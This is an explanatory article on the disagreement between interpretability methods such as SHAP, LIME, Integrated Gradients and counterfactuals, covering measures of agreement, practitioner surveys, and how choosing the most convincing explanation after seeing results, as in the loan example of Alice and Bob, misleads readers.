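# Choosing among interpretability methods that disagree, and guarding against cherry-picked explanations

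## Why one model decision can have several explanations

Machine-learning models, such as banks' credit-scoring systems and large language models, calculate outputs from inputs using numbers set during training, often millions of them. Nobody can tell why a model produced an output just by reading those numbers. Interpretability, also called explainable AI, is the field that tries to supply reasons. Its researchers have built dozens of explanation methods, which are procedures that take a model, and usually an input, and return an account of what the output depended on. These methods often give different accounts of the same case, so anyone explaining a model has to choose among them, and what readers are told depends on that choice.

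In an example adapted from *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), a bank's model refuses a loan to a woman named Alice, and an analyst named Bob has to tell her why. One explanation method ranks income as the main reason, and another ranks the length of her employment first. Bob then searches for a change to her application that would have reversed the decision, and finds that the model would have accepted her if she had applied as a man. In the paper's version, Bob tells Alice that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more in income and two more years of work, and doesn't mention the result about gender. His explanation seems reasonable to her, and she gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds.

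Nothing he told her was false. How several answers can all be right about one model becomes clear from what the methods compute.

### What the methods compute

An attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature moves slightly and the others stay put. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out where this goes wrong. Let a score climb from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and stay flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, although without it the score would be 0. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a reference (often called a baseline), an input to compare the case against, such as an all-black image. The method adds up the gradients along the straight line from the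 reference $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

Here $g_i(\alpha)$ is the gradient for feature $i$ at the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line. The contributions of all features then sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that needs no gradients. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text, and records the model's output on each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation.

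SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Features enter one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the expected output when it enters. Since that change depends on which features came before, SHAP averages it over every possible order:

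$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. In practice, the remaining features usually take their values from reference data.

In a small example from Sundararajan and colleagues, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley rule divide credit for the same score differently. The score is the smaller of two numbers, which can be read as an applicant's points for income and for years in work. The reference is (0, 0) and the applicant has (1, 3). Income is the smaller number all along the straight line between them, so Integrated Gradients gives income all the credit. The Shapley rule adds the features one at a time and averages the results over both orders. The first feature added changes nothing because the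 other is still at zero, and the second raises the score to 1, so each feature gets half the credit. Both calculations are correct, and Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input for which the model would have decided differently. It includes no scores. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was denied a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but finding the smallest requires some way to compare the size of a change of job with that of a change of income. Wachter and colleagues expected one decision to have several useful counterfactuals.

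Other methods examine a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from these activations, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Belinkov (2021) stresses this in *Probing Classifiers*, because training the probe doesn't involve the model's original task.

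A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied sparse autoencoders to models such as the small Pythia-70M, with a penalty that discourages using many features at once. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the same basic design, in which an encoder computes how strongly each learned feature is present and a decoder rebuilds the activations from those strengths. People then try to work out what each feature stands for.

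A circuit is a part of a network said to carry out a particular behaviour, drawn as a graph of components and their connections. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that such graphs may capture only some of the computation behind a behaviour, and that many sparse-autoencoder features may have no causal effect on what the model does.

Finally, a language model can write an explanation of its own answer, either as a rationale or as step-by-step reasoning before the answer. This kind of explanation is the easiest to read, but the model generates it by the same process that produced the answer, and nothing in that process requires it to describe what caused the answer.

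### One output or a whole model

Alice wants to know about one decision, while a regulator might want to know whether the model discriminates in general. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals are local methods, which explain single outputs. Global methods try to describe the model's logic across all inputs, for example by extracting rules that approximate it. Probes, sparse autoencoders and many circuits are closer to global methods because researchers usually build them from many inputs, although people also use them to examine single outputs.

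An answer to one of these questions does not answer the other. As Ribeiro and colleagues note, a feature can matter a great deal overall but hardly at all near one input, or the reverse. A model might rely almost entirely on income overall, while gender still decides cases near the threshold, such as Alice's.

### Faithful and convincing

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually computes, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that researchers had been confusing the two. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that is plausible but doesn't match how the model made the prediction. They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation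 marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, even though every explanation would be false.

So neither users' approval nor their success at a task is evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. The problem is most serious for explanations that models write as text. A generator trained on human-written explanations learns to produce what people would write, which may have little to do with the model being explained. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) argues that language models' explanations in general can be readable and persuasive yet depart from the decision process, giving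 users unwarranted confidence.

But faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg think we will probably never find a perfectly faithful one. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input.

### Why there is usually no true explanation to compare with

In most real applications, there is no known correct explanation that could settle a disagreement between methods, as Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. People use explanation methods precisely for models that are too complex to understand otherwise.

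*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) makes the stronger claim that a single "true internal reason" generally does not exist for a complicated model. Anyone with access to the model can inspect every step of its computation, but nobody can use the full computation as an explanation, and there is more than one reasonable way to shorten it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) similarly concludes that every attribution method rests on choices, such as what it means for a feature to be "absent".

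Even a fully transparent model can have several correct explanations for one decision. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the applicant's value minus the average in the reference data. Suppose income has a positive weight and Alice earns €25,000. Her income counts against her if the reference data covers all applicants, who earn €40,000 on average, but in her favour if it covers only the applicants the bank refused, who earn €20,000 on average. The model, the method and the applicant are the same, and both SHAP values are correct, but the sign changes because Alice is compared with a different group.

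Even when a decision has several explanations, they may not be equally good. Bordt and colleagues accept that tests can rule out unreasonable methods, such as those whose output barely depends on the model, but deny that a test could identify the one correct method among those that remain. A common test is to alter the pixels that an attribution ranks highest and see whether the model's score drops. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the score may drop only because the altered image is unlike anything in the model's training data. They found no empirical test that could distinguish this effect from a fault in the model or the attribution method.

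### Where the variety comes from

The disagreement people notice first is between different methods applied to the same model. Bordt and colleagues used four attribution methods to explain one model's income prediction for the same person, based on twelve features. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first feature, while a counterfactual-based method attributed the largest share to the ninth. Krishna and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who had seen one explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against the denial.

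Counterfactual methods disagree at least as much. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) compared several of them on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One method changed only the entry for the applicant's bank account, another changed only the entry for other investments, and a third changed all fourteen features, including sex.

One method can also give different explanations under different settings or random seeds (the starting values for a program's random choices). LIME's explanations depend on how many altered copies it draws and how quickly their weight falls with distance. Because it draws the copies at random, two runs with identical settings can differ. SHAP's explanations depend on the reference data, as the example of Alice's income showed. Some counterfactual methods return several answers in one run, and Bordt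 and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each individual in a German credit dataset. Methods that work on a network's internals can vary too. Barez and colleagues list changes in features from one training seed to the next as a known failing of sparse autoencoders.

The remaining source of disagreement is the choice of model. Many different models may predict equally well, and a developer deploys one of them, often for no deep reason. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) with comparable performance. The two agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations differed even for a patient on whom they agreed. On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. In these cases, each explanation may be perfectly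 faithful to its own model. Alice only needs an explanation of the model that refused her, but a researcher who wants to learn from a model why people default on loans has a problem, because an equally accurate model may suggest different reasons.

The statistician Leo Breiman named this last phenomenon the "Rashomon Effect" in 2001. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, quotes his definition: there is often "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate. The name comes from a Japanese film that tells contradictory stories about the death of a samurai. Later authors use "Rashomon set" to mean all models of a given kind whose performance is within a stated margin of the best. Breiman's term refers to multiple models, but Goethals and colleagues apply it to the many counterfactuals that a single algorithm can return for a single model.

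He offered the idea as a warning against drawing conclusions from simple models that fit well. D'Amour reports that larger and more accurate models don't converge on the same way of solving a task either. With 39 colleagues, he trained sets of neural networks that usually differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. Within each set, the networks did about equally well on the ordinary test. They differed much more, sometimes by a factor of ten, in their performance on changed inputs, such as pixelated images or text with the gender of pronouns switched.

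### Cherry-picking

The specification of an explanation consists of the model, data, method, settings, seeds and the rule for choosing what to report. Informally, cherry-picking is reporting an explanation because of what it shows, when the stated rule would have selected another. Hinns and colleagues also give a formal definition. Bob clearly cherry-picked, because he had said he preferred explanations that change fewer features, but he gave Alice one that changed two features instead of the one about gender, which changed one.

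Goethals and colleagues are concerned with people who do this knowingly, for example by rerunning a method with a random element until they get an answer they like. The practice is hard to challenge because the answer is still technically correct. It can also happen without bad intent. A data scientist whose team has agreed on standard settings might get a strange-looking attribution, assume the settings are at fault, and adjust them until the result makes sense. She believes she has fixed a bug, but she has also chosen which result to report by how plausible it looked, and her readers will assume it came from the standard procedure.

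Everyone who explains a model has to choose a method, so choosing one is not by itself cherry-picking. The choice should rest on good reasons that were in place before the results. If Bob's bank had decided in advance to report only changes that an applicant can act on, it would have been right under that rule to tell Alice about income and years of work. One could still object that the rule would keep every applicant from learning about gender. That is an objection to the specification, which Hinns and colleagues keep separate from cherry-picking. Their definition assumes a sound specification and leaves open whether the specification is fair.

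## Measuring disagreement, and how practitioners settle it

Two explanation methods almost never give identical scores, so measuring how often they disagree requires deciding which differences matter. Krishna and colleagues asked 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies about this in half-hour interviews. All 25 used methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed.

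The interviewees mostly ignored the sizes of the scores. All but one thought scores from different methods were not directly comparable, because LIME's are the coefficients of a fitted formula while SHAP's are shares of the model's output. They relied instead on each method's list of the top five or ten features. Twenty-one considered two explanations to disagree if the lists contained different features, 19 if a top feature had opposite signs, and 18 if the order differed. Sixteen also checked the order of particular features they cared about, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision.

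### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them use only the top $k$ features of each explanation, meaning the $k$ features with the largest scores regardless of sign. The remaining two compare the order of a whole set of features, which the user selects. Suppose that a model rates a defendant as likely to reoffend, and that two methods explain the rating with five features:

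| Feature | Method A | Rank in A | Method B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | +0.40 | 1 | +0.25 | 2 |
| Age | −0.30 | 2 | −0.35 | 1 |
| Length of stay in jail | +0.20 | 3 | −0.10 | 4 |
| Sex | +0.05 | 4 | +0.01 | 5 |
| Race | +0.02 | 5 | +0.15 | 3 |

With $k = 3$ for the top-$k$ measures and all five features for the other two, the results are:

| Measure | Definition | Value |
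|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ features that are on both lists | 2/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that are on both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that are on both lists in the same position | 0 |
| Signed-rank agreement | Share that are on both lists with the same sign and position | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two orders, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | 0.6 |
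| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that both methods put in the same order | 0.7 |

Both top-three lists contain prior offences and age, with matching signs, which gives 2/3 for feature and sign agreement. But the methods swap first and second place, so no feature holds the same position in both and the two rank measures are zero. For the rank correlation, let $d$ be the difference between a feature's two ranks. The five differences are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, and their squares add up to 8:

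$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{5 \times 24} = 0.6$$

Five features form ten pairs. The methods order three of those pairs differently (prior offences and age, stay and race, sex and race), so they agree on 7 out of 10.

The same two explanations therefore score 0.7 on pairwise agreement and 0 on rank agreement, so an analyst can make the methods look consistent or discredit them by choosing which measure to report. The choice of $k$ also changes the result. Feature agreement is 0 at $k = 1$, 1 at $k = 2$ and 2/3 at $k = 3$, and it must be 1 at $k = 5$, where both lists contain every feature. The measures can also miss the most important disagreement. The methods give the length of stay opposite signs, but this doesn't affect sign agreement at $k = 3$ because stay is not on B's list. Since an analyst can cherry-pick the measure of disagreement as well as the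 explanation, the measure and $k$ belong in the specification.

It also helps to know what two unrelated explanations would score. If both methods ranked $n$ features at random, their feature agreement would average $k/n$, their rank agreement $1/n$, their pairwise agreement 1/2 and their rank correlation zero. In the example, random lists would average a feature agreement of 0.6, so the 2/3 is hardly evidence that the methods have anything in common.

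Many researchers also use Pearson's correlation, which is not one of these six measures and compares scores instead of ranks. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives a pair of explanations with a Pearson correlation of 1, although the features come in a very different order. In another of its pairs, the features have the same order by size, so the Spearman correlation is 1.00, but the Pearson correlation is −0.83. For the defendant above, Pearson's correlation is 0.80, higher than any value in the table.

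### Results for tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues measured how far six methods agree in practice. Two of them, LIME and KernelSHAP (a form of SHAP that works on any model), alter the input and measure how the output changes. The other four use gradients: the plain gradient; Gradient*Input, which multiplies the gradient by the feature's value; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many slightly altered copies of the input; and Integrated Gradients. For methods that rely on sampling, the researchers drew enough samples that more would hardly have changed the result, so the disagreement they found is mostly not random noise.

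The tabular datasets were COMPAS, which covers 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, and the German credit data, which covers 1,000 loan applicants with twenty features each. On a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders. Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly with each other, as did Gradient*Input and Integrated Gradients, but the first two disagreed strongly with the other two.

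Feature agreement looked somewhat better on COMPAS, but the main comparison used the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, and random lists would score 0.71 on average. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, and it was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suspect that disagreement grows with the number of features and model complexity.

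The text results fit that suspicion. An LSTM, a network that reads words in sequence, sorted sentences from news articles by topic. The researchers set $k$ to 11, a quarter of the average sentence length. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement was below 0.1, so at least nine in ten of the top words differed in identity or position. Random orders would score about 0.02.

Krishna and colleagues applied explanation methods to a standard image classifier, ResNet-18, on 1,449 photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP scored regions of each image, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The gradient methods scored individual pixels, and two of them, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues conclude that disagreement could depend heavily on how finely the image is divided. This is plausible, but the two comparisons also involve different methods, so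 the division into pixels may not be the only cause. Someone could accurately cite either correlation as evidence of how well explanation methods agree on this classifier.

### Counts from other studies

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared methods on language tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which rescales pairwise agreement $p$ to run from −1 to 1 ($\tau = 2p - 1$ when there are no ties). The average $\tau$ was 0.27 among LIME, Integrated Gradients, two forms of SHAP and DeepLIFT (which traces the difference from a reference back through the network). This means that, on average, two methods ranked about 63% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

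Average agreement differed greatly between models. On a BiLSTM, an older kind of network, $\tau$ averaged 0.43. On DistilBERT, a small transformer (the design behind today's language models), it averaged 0.11, which means two methods ordered about 55% of pairs the same way. For one set of film reviews, agreement between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT fell from 0.87 on the BiLSTM to 0.05, almost no correlation, on DistilBERT. DistilBERT was the more accurate model on all five datasets.

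Recent studies of credit models report more agreement about which features matter than about their order. On the German credit data, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that several versions of SHAP had the same top ten features, while LIME shared only six with them. Even two of the SHAP versions put only seven features in the same positions. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a loan-default model with 17 input columns. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, against about six for random lists, but only one of their top three. LIME's top feature, outright home ownership, was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. On the eight shared features, $\tau$ was 0.43, which with so few features is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The SHAP rankings were averaged over 100 applicants and the LIME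 rankings over 50, so part of the gap may come from the samples.

Some papers also report good agreement. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) gives a Pearson correlation of 0.8 between LIME and SHAP scores on Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions, and concludes that the two methods focus on similar words. That may well be true, but the correlation alone doesn't show it. The two explanations of the defendant's rating have the same Pearson correlation, although they differ on the most important feature and on the direction of another feature's effect.

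### Disagreement about language models

Training-data attribution methods for language models score each training document, rather than each input word, for its contribution to an output. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 such methods on seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, similarity measured by a separate text-embedding model, and shared words. Agreement between families was low on all the models, and the correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings was negligible.

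Here too, whether methods agree depends on the measure. Besides rank correlation, Schoenegger and Roth tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Within the gradient family, some pairs of methods had almost no rank correlation but predicted each other's pairwise rankings well. Schoenegger and Roth take this as a sign that one method can still substitute for another. However, they fitted the prediction separately for each output, with a weight that could be negative, so a method that ranked all documents in reverse order would also count as perfectly predictable. Rankings that match for some outputs and are reversed for others would produce this pattern, because the correlations would cancel out in the average. They also warn that someone acting in bad faith could use their results to select the method that supports a desired claim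 about the training data.

Explanations that language models write about their own decisions can also conflict. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) had models decide whether two records describe the same thing, then give both an attribution and a counterfactual explanation. If the two are consistent, the counterfactual should mostly change features that the attribution ranks highly. The overlap was small for ChatGPT-5 and especially for Llama-3.1, whatever the prompt, while Claude-4.6 was more consistent. A small overlap does not prove that either explanation is false, because the easiest change that reverses a decision need not involve the most important feature. In Alice's case, changing gender was the easiest way to reverse the decision, but neither attribution method ranked gender first.

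### Whether agreement is evidence

Neely and colleagues argue against judging an explanation method by how well it agrees with other methods. This practice had become common in the debate over attention weights, the numbers that set how much a network draws on each word. Some researchers had dismissed these weights as explanations because they correlated poorly with other methods, while others had defended modified versions because they correlated better. Neely and colleagues object that there is no good reason to treat any of the other methods as the standard. A ranking of words by importance captures only a narrow part of what a model does, so several different rankings may be equally faithful.

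Agreement between methods does not establish that they are right, either. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a probe, a small neural network, to tell whether a film review was positive from 116 sparse-autoencoder features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They then used several methods to estimate which features the probe relied on. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient*Input agreed fairly well, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. The researchers also raised each feature inside GPT-2 and recorded how far the model's preference shifted between "wonderful" and "awful". The methods' scores had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of this shift, and none of the methods predicted its direction.

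With a linear probe, the three methods become the same formula and agree perfectly, but they did no better. These results are limited because the methods explained the probe while the intervention acted on GPT-2 itself, so some of the mismatch may lie between the two. Still, anyone who took the methods' agreement as confirmation would have been wrong about GPT-2.

Agreement among methods proves little, and an outlier is sometimes, but not always, the most biased method. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two language models on random sequences of words and punctuation with random labels, so that no word or position should have mattered. Some methods still favoured particular words or positions, and the method that differed most from the others had the strongest bias. But in Xie and Al-Moubayed's results, the outlier in the neural-network version was the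 probe's plain weights, whose correlations with the other methods were at most 0.04. In the linear version, those weights were the only scores that predicted the direction of a feature's effect, with a correlation of 0.41.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tried to prevent disagreement by training networks with a penalty for differences between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. This also increased agreement between other methods. On a housing dataset, pairwise agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56% to 79%. On another dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The researchers don't claim that the penalty makes a model easier to interpret, and they suspect that it makes the model closer to linear. Retraining also can't explain a model that is already in use, such as the one that refused Alice.

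Disagreement between methods can be useful even when it isn't treated as a score of their quality. *XALIGN* (2026) presents a tool for comparing attributions with rule-based explanations of the same model, on the view that their differences give insight into the model's behaviour. In a study by Neely and colleagues, for example, two methods with SHAP in their names had an average agreement of only 0.28, so a report that says only that an analyst "used SHAP" doesn't identify the method.

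### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues also studied what people do when explanations conflict. Their introduction reports 24 participants, but the section on the study reports 25, with 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network, drawn from a pool of 15, one for each pair of methods. According to the appendix, each example was the defendant on whom the two methods' rankings correlated most. Even so, participants answered 68% of the time that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

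Whenever participants saw a disagreement, they had to say which explanation they would rely on. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was one of the two options, compared with 7.0% for Gradient*Input. The most common reason for a choice (33%) was that one method was inherently better, because of its theory or its more recent paper. Other reasons were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition (32%) and that LIME or SHAP is the usual choice for tabular data (23%).

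Choosing the explanation that fits one's intuition is worse than the other two reasons because the choice depends on what the explanation shows. It can lead to the same unintended cherry-picking as adjusting a method's settings until the result makes sense. Choosing a method for its theory or because its paper is the newest avoids that dependence, but none of the three reasons involves checking whether the explanation matches the model.

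Participants gave similar accounts of their own work, though only a few people answered. Of the 19 who answered the question, 14 had met disagreement at work. Seven of those 14 (50%) settled it by personal rules of thumb, which one described as "data scientists picking their favorite algorithm". Five (36%) had no way to settle it, and two (14%) would use some measure of faithfulness. The paper's prominent figure of 86%, for those who use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do, therefore represents twelve people.

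Later studies suggest that practice has not changed much. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts in language technology. Eight had used SHAP and seven LIME, and some added other methods to compare explanations, but only four said their methods met their goals. *Position* (2026), which calls for firmer foundations in the field, includes a survey of practitioners. Respondents named 16 attribution techniques, and 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. *Position* acknowledges that people who find explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. The share who do not know how to check quality could therefore be higher among practitioners in general.

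## Why choosing the most convincing explanation misleads

When explanations conflict, many practitioners rely on the one that fits their intuition. An analyst who does this would often find a convincing explanation even if it were wrong, so her result deserves less weight than if she had named the method in advance. This is true even if she is competent and honest, though her explanation may still be right.

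### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that a bank's model ignores income, and that an analyst runs six explanation methods on one refusal. Each method has a probability of 0.10 of producing a convincing but false display in which income is the main reason. If the methods err independently, the probability that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - 0.9^6 = 0.47$$

An analyst who always picks the most convincing display will therefore report a false story about income in almost half of such cases, although each method produces one only a tenth of the time. With thirty independent runs, the probability rises to 0.96. Trying only five settings of each method produces thirty runs.

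Runs of one method under different settings are not really independent, though, and neither are methods with similar designs. Shared errors lower the probability that at least one method produces a false story. If all six methods produced false stories in exactly the same cases, the probability would stay at 0.10. If they formed three independent pairs, and the two methods in each pair always gave the same result, it would be $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.27$. It can also rise, to 0.60 at most, if the methods err in different cases. Rank correlations between methods don't determine the true probability, because they don't measure how often two methods produce the same false story.

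A convincing display can also be true. Suppose that when the model really does depend on income, each method has a probability of 0.6 of displaying this convincingly. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds a reader gave the claim beforehand by this ratio gives the odds she should give it afterwards. For one method named in advance, the ratio is 0.6/0.1 = 6. For the best of six it is

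$$\frac{1 - 0.4^6}{1 - 0.9^6} = \frac{0.996}{0.469} \approx 2.1$$

A reader who starts from even odds should therefore reach 86% in the first case but only 68% in the second. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of independent methods:

| Methods tried | Chance of a convincing display if there is no dependence | Chance if the dependence is real | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
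|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 6.0 | 86% |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.996 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 30 | 0.96 | >0.999 | 1.04 | 51% |

After thirty tries, a convincing display is worth almost nothing, because the analyst would nearly always have found one.

An analyst who shows only the best of the six displays hides how many were convincing, and that number should strongly affect what the reader believes. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the dependence is real and sees all six displays should lower her confidence to 9% if only one is convincing, because a real dependence would usually appear in three or four of them. If three are convincing, she should raise it to 95%.

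### One method for all cases, or a new choice for each

Now suppose the bank has 100 refusals, and income played no part in any of them. One analyst picks a method beforehand and reports its output every time. On average, ten of her reports wrongly suggest that income mattered, and ninety don't. Some of the ninety may look strange, and readers who see many strange results can start to question whether the method works on this model.

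Her colleague chooses the most convincing of six displays separately for each refusal, and reports about 47 false stories. His readers have no way to notice the problem, because each method appears in his report only where its output looked sensible. A method that produces nonsense for most refusals will therefore seem reliable. Applicants also become harder to compare. If he explains one refusal with SHAP and the next with LIME, a difference between the two explanations may come from the methods alone.

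Choosing one method for all hundred cases limits the number of false stories, even if the analyst looks at the results first. Each method's count varies by chance around ten, and the highest of the six counts averages about 14. That is far fewer than the 47 she would get by choosing a method separately for each case.

### Forking paths

Statisticians call this problem p-hacking. Researchers try many analyses and publish only those that give a "significant" result. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to people who deliberately search for a model that gives the explanation they want. They note that people who lack time or experience can also settle on explanations that support a conclusion they already hold.

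The problem can arise even when researchers run only one analysis. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) describe researchers who would have run a different analysis if the data had looked different. In their example, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on mathematics problems about health care, and Republicans on problems about the military. A pattern found only among men would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological, but so would one found only among women, who might be more sensitive to context. The researcher tests only the pattern the data suggest and can truthfully deny having fished for it, yet several other patterns would also have counted as success.

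Someone explaining a model can do the same with one run of one method. Suppose an analyst suspects that the model judges applicants by their ability to repay, and runs SHAP once on Alice's refusal. If income ranks first, she reports income. If the attribution is spread across several employment features, she adds them together and reports employment. If the postcode ranks first, she treats it as a sign of wealth. Each reading is reasonable, and each supports her suspicion. But if her suspicion is false and each pattern has an independent 10% chance of appearing, she will find support for it 27% of the time, as if she had tried three methods.

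Gelman and Loken add that having many possible analyses matters much less when real effects are large and measurements are precise. The same holds for explanations. If each method produced a false story with probability 0.001 instead of 0.10, the best of six would still have a likelihood ratio of about 166. An analyst can rely on this only if she knows how often her methods produce false stories, and she can't learn that from a convincing display.

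### How people judge explanations

The example assumed that a method produces a convincing display six times as often when the dependence is real as when it is not. Experiments suggest that people may be much worse at telling good explanations from bad ones than this ratio implies.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) surveyed 197 data scientists about models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Some participants saw real output from either SHAP or another explanation tool. Others saw displays in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. The two groups were about equally confident that the explanations were reasonable. Those who saw the rearranged names were less confident in the model, so they had noticed something odd, but they seem to have blamed the model rather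 than the explanation. They still rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did.

The same researchers also watched 11 practitioners use these tools on data with planted faults. The researchers had replaced the true age with 38 for a tenth of the high earners, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four of the 11 questioned the jump. Another participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

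A more direct test of choosing by plausibility comes from Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?* They asked 47 law students which features a model for bail decisions should and should not use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted previous jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the wanted features, along with three simple sets of rules that imitated it. Each set gave the same answer as the model on 97% to 99% of test cases. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model itself or one set of rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

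| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the wanted features | 10% |
| Rules with none of these features | 70% |
| Rules with the wanted features only | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, but the differences are very large. Rules without race can imitate a model that uses race because other features carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the misleading rules on purpose, but an honest analyst could choose them by accident. If she had all three sets, saw that they imitated the model about equally well, and kept the one that seemed most sensible, she would probably pick the set that misled the most students.

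An explanation can mislead even when everything in it is true. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) asked 83 participants to judge eight candidates with the help of a model. The model predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. All participants saw the candidate's profile and the model's prediction, and some also saw accurate but irrelevant material, such as charts of the candidate's grades and descriptions of similar candidates. Those who saw the most material agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, against 69.5% for the others. They also followed it more often when it was wrong (89.3% against 75.3%). No participant fully worked out how the model made its predictions. If extra detail makes an explanation more convincing, choosing the most convincing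 explanation will favour methods with elaborate displays.

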